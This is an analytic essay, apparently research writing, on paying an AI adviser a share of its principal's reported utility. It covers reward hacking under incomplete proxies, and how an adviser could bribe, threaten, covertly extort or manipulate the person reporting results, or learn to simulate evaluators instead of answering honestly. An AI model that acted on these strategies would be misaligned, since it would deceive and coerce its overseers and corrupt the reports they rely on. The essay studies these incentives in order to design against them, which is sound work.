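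Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers measure revenue and engagement and leave out the other two, which are harder to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16. As the robot shifts resources towards the measured attributes, utility rises to a maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. The designers would get the best result by stopping there. But the proxy is then 10 and can still rise to about 14.1, so the robot continues until diversity and well-being are both 0. By then, utility has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

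The loss here is mild because no attribute can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of utility, however low, the robot ends up at or below it if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of proxy attributes and every method of optimisation, but only if a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. The typical reason is diminishing returns, where the thousandth unit of revenue adds less utility than the first or uses up more of everything else.

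Without that condition the guarantee fails. If utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum cannot exceed 10, a robot that optimises only one attribute can trade the other away one for one indefinitely while utility stays at 10. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy as far as possible. It gives no reason to expect harm from a little optimisation, which helps in the website example.

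Wang and Huang (2026) claim a more general result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny: the quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. They conclude that the agent will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses. In their model, the agent gives an evaluated dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and every other dimension the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the principal cares about the dimension, r is how heavily the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the principal's own objective.

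Suppose an agent has 100 hours to spend on a plan that should cut costs and keep up staff morale. The principal cares equally about the two, so both have w = 1. The evaluation covers only costs, with r = 1. Let the quality of each dimension be the square root of the hours the agent spends on it. The best split for the principal is 50 hours each, which gives a total quality of 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

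If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for costs and 0.5 for morale. Because quality is the square root of hours spent, the agent does best by dividing its hours in proportion to the squares of its weights, so it spends 80 hours on costs and 20 on morale. Total quality is √80 + √20, or about 13.4, a loss of 5%. If λ is 0.9, the weight on morale drops to 0.1, the agent spends about one hour on morale, and the loss is 23%.

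Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 work on agents with several tasks, in which paying a teacher a fixed salary can be better than rewarding test scores, because the reward draws effort away from teaching that no test measures. Likewise, in the cost-savings example, if the principal stops rewarding savings altogether, both of the agent's weights become 0.5 and it returns to the best split. This only works if the agent already cares about the principal's objective. At λ = 1 it doesn't, so without a reward it has no reason to do anything in particular.

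Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the evaluation leaves out some dimensions of quality, but their axioms don't imply this. Suppose the evaluator assesses both dimensions and gives one score, q₁ + q₂. The score has one dimension and quality has two, so all the axioms hold. The agent then maximises λ(q₁ + q₂) + (1 − λ)(q₁ + q₂), which equals q₁ + q₂, and it spends 50 hours on each dimension, with no distortion.

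They reply to an objection of this sort that a single score controls behaviour in only one direction. That is correct, and it matters for the share rule, which bases payment on a single number. But if that number is the principal's utility, changes in the other directions don't affect her utility, so their theorem is no objection to using an accurate number. The theorem does apply to a definition that leaves out something the principal values, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's reasons for incompleteness suggest that most definitions do.

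The size of the distortion also depends on how effort on one dimension affects the others. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured dimension can improve an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. In the example, if cutting costs sensibly also raised morale, the agent would neglect morale less than calculated.

### How exact the definition has to be

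Instead of asking how much an omission costs, one can ask which imperfect definitions are completely safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. In symbols, a pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

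J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two functions.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs, even though it leaves out the kitchen. The proxy can also ignore some differences in the rooms' values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than the kitchen alone.

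These cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom can give a higher reward to behavior that is worth less to the owner. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 earns a proxy reward of only 0.9 on average, but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

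Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once the agent can choose from all such policies. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank every policy as the true reward does, and trivial ones that rank all policies equally. Suppose the agent can mix policies freely. Two unhackable reward functions must share a best policy and a worst policy, so we can rescale both functions to give these policies scores of 1 and 0. Now suppose some other policy scores 0.4 on the true reward and 0.6 on the proxy. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the best policy and the worst scores 0.5 on both. The true reward ranks this mixture above the other policy and the proxy ranks it below, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, the two scores must agree for every policy.

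The same reasoning applies to an adviser choosing between uncertain plans. Suppose the principal's definition is correct for the outcomes worth 100 and 0 but puts the middle outcome at 55 when it is really worth 50. Plan B brings the middle outcome for certain, while a gamble has a 52% chance of 100 and otherwise brings 0. The definition favours plan B by 55 to 52, but the principal would be better off with the gamble, by 52 to 50. Any error in the relative values of outcomes will make the adviser rank some pair of plans wrongly.

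But the mistake lowers her utility by only 2. If a definition is never wrong by more than ε about any outcome, the adviser overrates the plan it picks by at most ε and underrates the best plan by at most ε, so the principal loses at most 2ε. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is "arguably too strict". It also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which optimising the proxy is unlikely to uncover. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking, although they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which it did in five of nine settings.

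*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more forgiving definition of reward hacking, from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a definition of utility that sometimes loses the principal 2 is acceptable as long as she ends up no worse off than before. The paper includes a proof that the repaired reward functions meet the standard. However, the repairs depend on feedback, so the definition of utility isn't fixed once and for all.

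The bound of 2ε is reassuring only when ε is small compared with what is at stake, which can be hard to judge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward M for reaching a terminal goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a means. Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent can collect it once every 100 steps, for an average of 10 per step. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal instead, it collects 50 per step from the proxy and never reaches the terminal goal. The error of 50 is only a twentieth of M, but it is five times the best average true reward the agent could have earned.

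The definition's error can also be largest for outcomes its writers didn't consider. An adviser with a full definition searches for the plan with the highest utility under that definition, and a plan can rank first because the definition overstates its utility. Even if the definition is accurate for every outcome the writers considered, that puts no bound on ε for the rest.

### Working with an incomplete definition

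Defenders of defining utility in advance can answer that many tasks are narrow and have results that are simple to check. A computer can check whether a chess move is legal and whether each line of a formal proof is valid. Wang and Huang themselves allow that evaluation may cover every dimension in formal verification, where software checks a program against a mathematical specification. For such tasks, a principal loses very little by fixing the utility function beforehand.

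These cases are often safe because the agent can do only a few things. Skalse and colleagues find that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in how often they visit states and take actions, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Such a proxy may be only slightly simpler than the true reward. In a small world with two states and two actions, they find that it can rank two of the four deterministic policies equally, but that if it ranks three equally, it must rank all four equally. As the agent's options grow, the narrow reward again becomes a proxy for everything else people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that even a robot with the seemingly single task of getting coffee also has to avoid hurting people in the break room.

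Wang and Huang give a reason to expect this to get worse as agents acquire more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the next. If every pair adds one, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that maintains three checks per tool covers 30 of the 55 but only 300 of the 5,050. This count overstates the problem if most dimensions hardly matter. A check on the final result can also cover many interactions at once, for the same reason that a single accurate score doesn't distort the agent's effort. The argument is therefore strongest for harm that doesn't show in the final result.

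Another remedy is to let the reward refer to the full state of the world. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was can safely optimise the mentioned ones, provided the proxy values them correctly given the current levels of the others. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. On the website, the robot could trade revenue against engagement but couldn't change diversity or well-being. It would still need a list of what to leave unchanged, which is presumably long and which nobody has written. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard this remedy as hard to implement robustly.

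They also study a principal who revises the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee that she benefits, because before she reacts, the robot could make a tiny gain in an attribute the proxy includes and cause an enormous loss in one it omits. Her best plan for the worst case is therefore to switch the robot off immediately. So they add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. The principal then picks the attributes she currently cares most about relative to the resources they require. The robot's changes improve her utility as long as it stays close to the starting point, so she picks again before it moves too far.

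In the website example, the principal would start with revenue and engagement because they are scarce. Once all four attributes reached 5, she would have no reason to favour any pair and would stop the robot at the optimum. More generally, the guarantee no longer holds once the most valuable attribute outside the proxy matters as much as those inside it. If the robot also holds unmentioned attributes constant, and the principal pairs the most valuable attribute with the least valuable at each revision, the process converges on the best possible state.

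Revising the definition works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. The principal also has to be able to tell, at each revision, which attributes matter most in the current state. Since she judges real circumstances after the robot has begun to act, revision makes the definition safer by turning part of it into a series of later reports.

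### Whether a complete definition would be enough

Hudson claims that writing down the right function would solve much of the alignment problem, but in the 2023 exchange added the reservation "modulo inner alignment". *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) distinguishes outer alignment problems, where the objective is a poor statement of what people want, from inner alignment problems, where training on a well-specified objective produces behaviour that doesn't match it. In a sufficiently complex space of actions, training can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, and its outputs may be far from what the objective calls for.

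For example, suppose developers train an adviser on thousands of past decisions and score each recommendation with the correct utility function, but in every case the best plan was also the cheapest. An adviser that has learned to recommend the best plan and one that has learned to recommend the cheapest would receive identical rewards, so training wouldn't distinguish them. They would recommend different plans the first time the best plan isn't the cheapest. The utility function would reveal the mistake only once the developers scored such a case.

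A correct function would still help greatly with this problem. Developers could apply it to millions of simulated outcomes, look for cases where the adviser's recommendation falls short, and add those cases to the training, without waiting for real plans or asking a person to judge each result. The phrase "much of" therefore seems about right, provided the simulations resemble the decisions the adviser will face. Inner alignment is also no reason to prefer later reports, since a system trained on reports can equally well learn something other than what its reporters wanted.

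The share rule would still have a use if the principal had a complete utility function, although Hudson's original objection suggested otherwise. A principal who takes advice from a system that someone else trained can't retrain it to maximise her utility. If payment motivates that system, she can still offer it a share and use the function to calculate how much to pay.

The principal needs to know what happened to calculate the payment. Suppose a hospital's utility function gives 100 to a year without readmissions and subtracts a fixed amount for each patient who returns. If the records miss patients who were readmitted to another hospital, the calculated utility will be too high even though the function is correct. The adviser's reward is c × u(ω̂), where ω̂ is the recorded outcome, so the adviser maximises the expected utility of the recorded outcome, just as it maximises the expected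 report when the principal reports her utility later. An error in the calculated utility is again harmless if it is the same for every plan, but it can mislead the adviser if it depends on the plan. Fixing the function in advance prevents the adviser from raising its reward by changing what the principal thinks an outcome is worth, but an adviser that can alter the records may still gain by tampering with them.

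## How a later report rewards bribery, threats and manipulation

If the principal or a delegate reports the utility afterwards, the adviser can bribe, threaten or manipulate that person as well as alter the records. Whether it gains depends on how much this changes the report and on what the adviser must give up to do it.

### When influence pays

With a later report, the adviser receives c × r, where r is the utility that the reporter states. Suppose the adviser can raise r by Δr at a cost of k, measured in the same units as its reward. The cost includes effort, anything the adviser hands over, and any penalty it expects if someone finds out. If it would have recommended the same plan anyway, influence pays when c × Δr is greater than k. Sometimes, though, the report is easy to influence only under a plan that the adviser would otherwise reject. It then gives up some reward as well, and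 the condition becomes

c × Δr > k + reward forgone.

Suppose plan C is worth 20 to the principal but puts the adviser in charge of preparing the figures that the reporter sees. With some work, the adviser can get the reporter to state 90. At a 10% share, the extra 70 earns the adviser 7. Recommending C forgoes 4, because an honest report on C would earn the adviser only 2, while plan A earns it 6 on average. The adviser therefore gains from influencing the report when 7 > k + 4, or k < 3. The principal gets 20 instead of the 60 that plan A would have given her on average, and she pays the adviser 9 instead of an average of 6.

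The example depends on plan C being easier to misreport than plan A. Suppose the adviser could also get a report of 100 whenever plan A failed, at the same cost k. Plan A fails only 40% of the time, so it would earn the adviser 10 − 0.4k on average. That is more than 9 − k for any cost k, so the adviser would recommend A. The principal would overpay but still get good advice. An adviser that searches for the highest report will tend to find the plans that are worst for her, which are those that give it unusual access to the reporter or whose results are unusually easy to misrepresent.

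A smaller share makes influence less attractive if the adviser must give something up to exert it. The adviser prefers plan C to plan A when c × (90 − 60) is greater than k, so influence is worthwhile only if k is below 0.3 with a 1% share, or below 0.03 with a 0.1% share. The size of the share doesn't affect honest recommendations, although a smaller one gives the adviser less reason to do research. But if k is zero, the adviser prefers plan C at any share above zero, because it compares 9 with 6 at a 10% share, 0.9 with 0.6 at 1%, and 0.09 with 0.06 at 0.1%.

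For an AI adviser, k may often be close to zero, because the adviser has to write to the principal anyway and a slanted summary takes no more effort than a fair one. If influencing the principal takes no effort and can get a report of 100 for any plan, the adviser earns the same 10 whichever plan it recommends, so the principal learns nothing from its recommendation.

The risk of getting caught can deter the adviser even when influence is free. If the principal catches the adviser with probability p and then pays it nothing, free influence on plan C brings an expected 9 × (1 − p), which is less than 6 once p exceeds a third. This threshold is the same for every share, because a smaller share reduces the reward at risk and the gain from cheating in the same proportion. A fixed penalty doesn't shrink with the share, so even a small chance of it can deter an adviser with a small share. With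 a share of a thousandth, the adviser gains 0.03 by cheating, so a 1% chance of losing something it values at 5 is enough. To use such a penalty, the principal would have to find something that an AI system would mind losing.

If the reports serve only as a training signal, the adviser doesn't weigh the share k against anything. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reports, and the effort involved counts against that behaviour only if the developers subtract it from the reward. Many training procedures also rescale rewards before using them, so the size of k then makes no difference. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker observes that optimising human feedback gives a system an incentive to obtain positive feedback "by any means necessary".

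### A conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang conjecture that this problem gets worse abruptly as advisers become more capable. In what they call the *Goodhart regime*, the agent takes the evaluation as given and moves its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. In the *Campbell regime*, it also spends some of its effort on making its work harder to assess. (They exclude rewriting the evaluator's code.) They conjecture that the agent puts all its effort into real work until its capability passes some level, B\*, after which it puts some into weakening the evaluation.

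The reasoning is that real work has diminishing returns. An agent with few resources gains a lot from each extra unit of real work. As its resources grow, each extra unit adds less, until the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. A second conjecture is that there is a *capability trap*, in which the principal is worse off with an agent somewhat above B\* than with one just below it.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved either claim. They haven't shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability, and they rely on an assumption they call plausible but not undeniable, that a more capable agent's work is never easier to evaluate. They don't discuss a further gap. In their basic model, each dimension of quality that the evaluation covers adds to what the agent maximises, so an agent that made the evaluation cover fewer dimensions would lower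 its own score. The argument therefore needs a separate benefit from gaming the evaluation, and they assume one that grows with capability.

Under the share rule, that payoff is the adviser's share of the extra reported utility. Suppose a plan is truly worth 20√h if the adviser spends h hours on it, and each hour the adviser spends influencing the reporter adds 2 to the report. With 16 hours available, the adviser spends them all on the plan, because even the last hour adds about 2.5. After 25 hours, the plan is worth 100 and another hour of work on it would add just under 2, so the adviser spends any further hours on the reporter. With 50 hours available, it spends 25 on each, and the report reaches 150 while the true utility stays at 100.

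The trap requires influence to become more effective as the adviser becomes more capable. If each hour of influence adds 0.08 × B to the report instead of 2, the threshold is still 25 hours, but an adviser with 50 hours now adds 4 points to the report with each hour it spends on the reporter. It therefore spends only 6.25 hours on the plan, and the true utility falls to 50. The share cancels out of all these calculations because both activities use the same hours.

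The conclusion therefore depends on how fast influence improves compared with useful work. A principal whose tools for checking reports improved as quickly as influence did might never reach the threshold, and the returns on some work diminish very slowly. I would treat the conjecture as a reason to measure the two rates rather than as a forecast.

### Bribery

Suppose the principal has asked a delegate to report her utility, and plan A fails. A true report of 0 brings the adviser nothing, and a false report of 100 brings it 10. Let L be the bribe that would just make up for the delegate's guilt about lying and the risk to his job. Any bribe between L and 10 leaves both of them better off, so they can make a deal whenever L is less than 10. If L is 2 and they split the gain evenly, the adviser pays the delegate 6 and keeps 4.

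An AI system may have no money to offer, but it can do the delegate's other work for him or promise to favour him in a later recommendation. If it keeps that promise by recommending a plan that suits him but lowers the principal's utility by 20, an adviser with a 10% share loses only 2.

Bribing the principal herself is harder if she pays the reward with her own money. A false report of 100 then costs her 10, which is all the adviser gains, so the adviser can't compensate her in money and still profit. It would need to offer a favour worth more to her than what it gives up to provide it. But if the reward is only a training signal, she loses nothing by giving a high mark, and a small favour may be enough.

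Economists have studied bribed reporters since Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986), which adds a supervisor to the usual model of a principal and an agent. The agent knows how productive conditions are, the principal doesn't, and the supervisor sometimes obtains evidence of them. When conditions are good, the agent would like to pass off easy results as hard work, so he has reason to bribe the supervisor to suppress the evidence. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

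His remedy is to pay the supervisor at least as much for producing the evidence as the agent would pay to bury it. In the example, the principal could pay the delegate 10 for reporting that the plan brought her nothing. More generally, she could pay him c × (100 − r) while she pays the adviser c × r. Their rewards then total 10 whatever he reports, so they can't gain jointly from a false report. This costs her an extra 4 on average when the adviser recommends plan A. If she knows that lying costs the delegate at least 2, she can offer him slightly less.

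The adviser might also pay the delegate in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. When evidence is expensive to gather, a delegate who never looked is harder to tell apart from one who looked and found nothing.

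Paying the delegate for bad news also gives him a reason to report failure when the plan has succeeded. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. A delegate who can invent it can demand money from a successful adviser in return for telling the truth. Suppose the principal pays 10 for evidence of failure, and forging it costs the delegate 2. He would gain 8 by forging, and the adviser would lose its reward of 10, so he can demand anything between 8 and 10. That leaves the adviser with at most 2. Without the principal's bonus, forging would only cost the delegate 2, so the adviser could ignore the demand.

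*Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarree and Yun, 2010) concludes that a principal who fears encouraging extortion may do best to tolerate some bribery, but should never allow extortion. Both weaken incentives, but extortion is worse because it penalises good behaviour, whereas a bribe penalises bad behaviour.

With bribery, even splits as before and no bonus for bad news, the adviser still ranks the three plans correctly. It gets 10 when plan A succeeds and 4 when it fails, an average of 7.6. With plan B, the adviser pays the delegate 3.5 to report 100 instead of 50, and keeps 6.5. A worthless plan brings the adviser 4, which is closer to the other two than under honest reporting. Under extortion, even a success can leave the adviser with almost nothing, so it has little reason to prefer plan A to the others.

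The comparison between the two kinds of corruption assumes that the delegate knows he is lying and charges more for a bigger lie. An adviser that deceives him doesn't have to pay him for the lie. The models also assume that both sides keep a corrupt bargain. No court will enforce one, so either the adviser has to trust the delegate to file the false report, or the delegate has to trust the adviser to pay afterwards. Two parties who deal with each other every week can trust each other more easily than strangers can.

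### Threats

In the model of Khalil and colleagues, the supervisor extorts money from the agent. Hudson's objection to later reports concerns threats in the opposite direction, from the adviser to the reporter. Suppose the adviser threatens harm worth H to the reporter unless she files a false report, which would cost her L. She expects the harm with probability p if she refuses and p′ if she complies. She does better to yield when

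(p − p′) × H > L.

If H is 50, p is 0.3 and L is 12, yielding spares her an expected loss of 15 but loses her 12, so she should yield. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser will harm her even if she yields, yielding saves her only 10, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she expects it to return next week with another demand, which amounts to a larger L.

The adviser loses something when the reporter accepts a bribe, but with a threat it loses something when she refuses. Say the adviser would lose 4 by carrying out the threat. Once she has refused and the report is in, carrying it out would gain the adviser nothing, so an adviser that looks only at future consequences will leave her alone. A reporter who knows this will refuse. Such a threat is therefore credible only if the adviser has somehow committed to it, such as by setting up a program that deletes her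 files automatically unless a high figure appears in the database by Friday.

If the adviser can commit itself to carrying out the threat, it gains 10 if she yields and loses 4 if she doesn't. It therefore gains on average from making the threat when the probability that she yields is above 2/7, or about 29%.

Reputation can also commit an adviser to carrying out a threat, because doing so may persuade the next reporter to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay published on s-risks.org, points out that making threats also shows others that an agent is willing to be highly uncooperative. This may make them less cooperative too, and it rules out profitable trade with the victim later. An adviser that hopes for years of further work therefore has more to lose by making threats than one that expects its developers to replace it next month. Some threats need no commitment, because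 the adviser loses nothing by carrying them out. For example, an adviser that stops volunteering helpful information after a low report saves itself effort.

The reporter can try to commit herself too, by making it known that she never yields. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes in *Implicit extortion* that giving in to a committed extortionist typically has the best consequences in the individual case, but that a policy of giving in is a bad mistake because it attracts extortionists. A reply below the essay uses the same idea to distinguish extortion from trade, since you are worse off if others expect you to pay extortionists but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners.

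Christiano's main subject is a kind of extortion in which nobody states a threat. The manipulator just does something harmful whenever the target fails to do what it wants, and the target learns from experience to comply. He gives an example in which the manipulator wants $100 at a time and can cause $150 of trouble at a cost to itself of $500. That looks like a terrible bargain for the manipulator. But a target that has learned to pay will refuse only now and then, to see what happens. If it refuses one time in ten, the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on a single punishment, and is $400 ahead. Roughly, this works whenever

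payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε.

Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains for each dollar the target gives up, here 1. Destructive efficiency is the damage per dollar the manipulator spends, here 0.3. The last term, ε, is how often the target experiments with refusing, here 0.1. Punishment is expensive before the target has learned to pay, so the manipulator can begin with rewards. It might give the target $20 for every $10 the target sends, then slowly lower the reward and bring in the punishment once paying has become a habit. A bribe can turn into a threat this way with no clear moment when it changes.

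An adviser could use the same method on a reporter. After each low report, it would do the next project a little more slowly and make a few more mistakes, and after each high report it would work smoothly. The reporter may never suspect a threat. She may decide, perhaps correctly, that harsh marks confuse the system, and mark more gently. Christiano describes a similar case in which a company faces a secretly organised smear campaign every time it changes its product, and concludes that its customers dislike change.

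People have some protection, since they resent being pushed around and can work out why refusing keeps leading to trouble. But Christiano thinks an organisation is vulnerable if it drops whatever "has always worked out poorly in the past" without knowing why. Another AI system may be the most vulnerable reporter. If it is trained by reinforcement learning, it learns which reports lead to good results, but has no special way to distinguish an opponent's behaviour from events nobody intended.

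A commenter objected that a manipulator has to plan about as far ahead as a target that resists, so a learning system too short-sighted to resist would also be too short-sighted to extort. Christiano answered that the manipulators might be people, AI systems trained to imitate people, or learning systems whose reward encourages extortion. The objection carries some weight for an adviser trained on one report at a time, because its training gives no credit for a punishment that raises its reward three projects later. An adviser that plans ahead for reward doesn't have this limit. Christiano doesn't regard implicit extortion as an existential risk. He expects it to "wash out in the long run", since every agent can do it to every other. Even if that keeps the balance of power between agents steady, it doesn't make the reports any more accurate.

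### Manipulation

A reporter who has taken a bribe or given in to a threat knows that her figure is false, and an investigator might get her to admit it. But a manipulated reporter may believe her figure. The adviser can manipulate her by giving her false beliefs, showing her selected true evidence, or changing what she wants.

Plan C is worth 20, but any of these methods could get it reported as 90. The adviser could give the reporter false beliefs by telling her that a loss never happened or by showing her invented figures. Her standards would not change, and she would correct the report if she learned the facts.

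An adviser can present selective evidence without saying anything false. Suppose plan C had ten consequences, six worth 15 each and four worth −17.5 each, for a total of 90 − 70 = 20. If the adviser truthfully describes only the six good ones, the reporter arrives at 90. A reporter who knows there should be ten consequences can assume the worst about the missing four. But she often won't know how many there were, because one attraction of reporting later was not having to list every consequence beforehand.

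If the adviser changes the reporter's preferences, the reporter may know all ten consequences and still say 90, because she now cares less about the four bad ones. Her report is accurate by her present standards and too high only by the standards she had when she asked for advice, and the share rule doesn't specify which standards the adviser should serve. More facts won't make her revise the figure, so neither an audit nor a lie detector would find anything wrong.

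Influence can also make a report more accurate and still hurt the principal. In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), an interview about training on human feedback, the Berkeley researcher Emmons distinguishes *deceptive inflation*, in which a system makes its results look better than they are, from *overjustification*, in which it sacrifices some real quality to show people how well it has done.

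In the earlier case where the benefits of plan A are hard to see, the adviser expects a report of only 70 for a success worth 100, so it recommends plan B. Suppose the adviser can document a success, but this lowers the principal's utility by 10. A documented success is worth 90, the reporter says 90, and plan A averages 54. The adviser switches to plan A, and the principal gets 54 instead of 50. Plan A without documentation would give her 60, but the adviser has no reason to offer that. If documentation lowered her utility by 20, plan A would average only 48, and the adviser would go back to plan B.

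In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call this kind of effort *influence activities*. Employees engage in them to sway decisions in their own favour, and they take up time even when every claim is true. An organisation can reduce them by limiting access to the people who decide, or by deciding in a way that leaves less room for argument. But employees often know something useful, and a manager who refuses to listen misses it. Similarly, a reporter could end the adviser's persuasion by cutting off all contact, but the adviser may be the only one who understands what the plan did.

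One reasonable test of legitimate persuasion is whether the same method would have led the reporter to a lower figure if the facts had been worse. Pointing her to a reliable audit passes this test, but flattering her doesn't. Another test is whether the method would still work if she knew what the adviser was doing and why. Neither test is enough for judging changes in her preferences, since people can come to value something differently by learning about it, as they do with music. Her approval afterwards isn't enough to show that the change was legitimate, because she would be judging it by her new preferences. Her approval beforehand counts for more, although people sometimes change for the better in ways they would have refused.

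An adviser that passed all of these tests could still distort the reports, because the share rule rewards it for correcting only underestimates. Suppose plan D is worth 40, but its results are so hard to judge that an unaided reporter would be equally likely to report 10 or 70. The adviser explains her mistake when she is too low and says nothing when she is too high, so she reports 40 half the time and 70 the other half, an average of 55. Plan B is easy to judge and gets a report of 50. The adviser therefore recommends plan D, without having told the reporter anything false. She could correct for this by subtracting the expected error of 15, but she would need to know the expected error for each plan.

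*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) distinguishes manipulation from cooperation by their results. An agent has a *manipulation incentive* if it gains by influencing someone's actions in a way that lowers that person's utility, and a *cooperation incentive* if it gains by influencing them in a way that raises it. This definition is easy to formalize, but it counts some deception as cooperation. For example, an adviser that forged the documents for a successful plan A, without harming the principal, would move the report from 70 to the correct 100. That would make plan A worth recommending and leave the principal better off. The definition also takes the person's utility as given, so it doesn't cover influence that changes the person's preferences.

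Ward proves that if a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what the target wants, an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from her behaviour. For the share rule, this worst case is the one where every plan gets a report of 100. Ward notes that the evidence is useless to an observer who can't rule manipulation out, even if the manipulator does nothing. The observer can still learn something if he knows that certain people are harder to manipulate into certain behaviour. For example, if turning a 0 into a 100 takes more work than turning an 80 into a 100, a high report is still some evidence of a good result.

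### Asking the adviser what happened

A reporter who doubts her own judgement might ask the adviser directly whether the plan worked. Asking helps less than she might hope if developers trained the adviser to answer such questions by rewarding answers that people judged correct. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how far such training can produce honesty. They call a fact *latent* if the people asking can't observe it, and an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely.

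One of their examples is a system that learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. An engineer inspects each piece, makes a best guess, and rewards the system with 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The developers want the system to report whether the code is correct, but it could instead learn to report what the engineer will think. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does this an *evaluation simulator*.

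Friedl and colleagues' first theorem concerns an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training, which are mistakes that the system can predict. If an engineer misjudges one piece of code in five at random, the true answer still earns a reward 80% of the time, so the best policy is to answer honestly. But if he misses a certain kind of subtle bug 70% of the time, then for code with that bug, "correct" earns 0.7 on average and "incorrect" earns 0.3. They prove that every system capable enough to find the best policy will then be dishonest and report the evaluator's opinion.

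Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Telling the truth and predicting the evaluator then lead to the same answers in every training case, so the rewards favour neither. If the evaluator would be wrong in other cases, and the training method doesn't favour any one system over others that score equally well, training may produce an evaluation simulator. Such a system would look honest until it met code too subtle for the engineer to evaluate correctly.

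The paper's title is stronger than this result. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method can *guarantee* honesty if it depends only on the system's behaviour and has no preference among equally capable systems. They don't prove that dishonesty is likely when the feedback is perfect, or that an honest system can't exist. The theorem might not apply to a method that examined the system's internal workings, or to one that favoured truth-telling over predicting the evaluator. They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it really is.

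Friedl and colleagues want training that leaves a system honest later, when nobody is rewarding its answers. They distinguish this from rules for paying forecasters, which reward an honest answer in the situation at hand. Their first theorem is therefore not about payment, but it has a close counterpart for an adviser that wants to be paid. If the adviser earns a share of the figure the reporter states, and she relies on its account of the results, it does best by giving whichever account leads her to state the highest figure. The paid adviser would therefore like to raise her opinion of the results, whereas an evaluation simulator at least aims to match it.

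The first theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects nothing except its own reward, so the engineer forms his opinion independently. Under that assumption the system can only predict his mistakes, whereas an adviser that prepares the evidence can cause them.

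## Whether the principal will report honestly

The principal can also gain by making a false report. Suppose the reward is a real payment and plan A succeeds, so she has 100 and owes the adviser 10. If she reports 0, she keeps the 10. An adviser that foresees this expects no reward from any plan, so it has no reason to choose plan A over plan B, or to do research before choosing.

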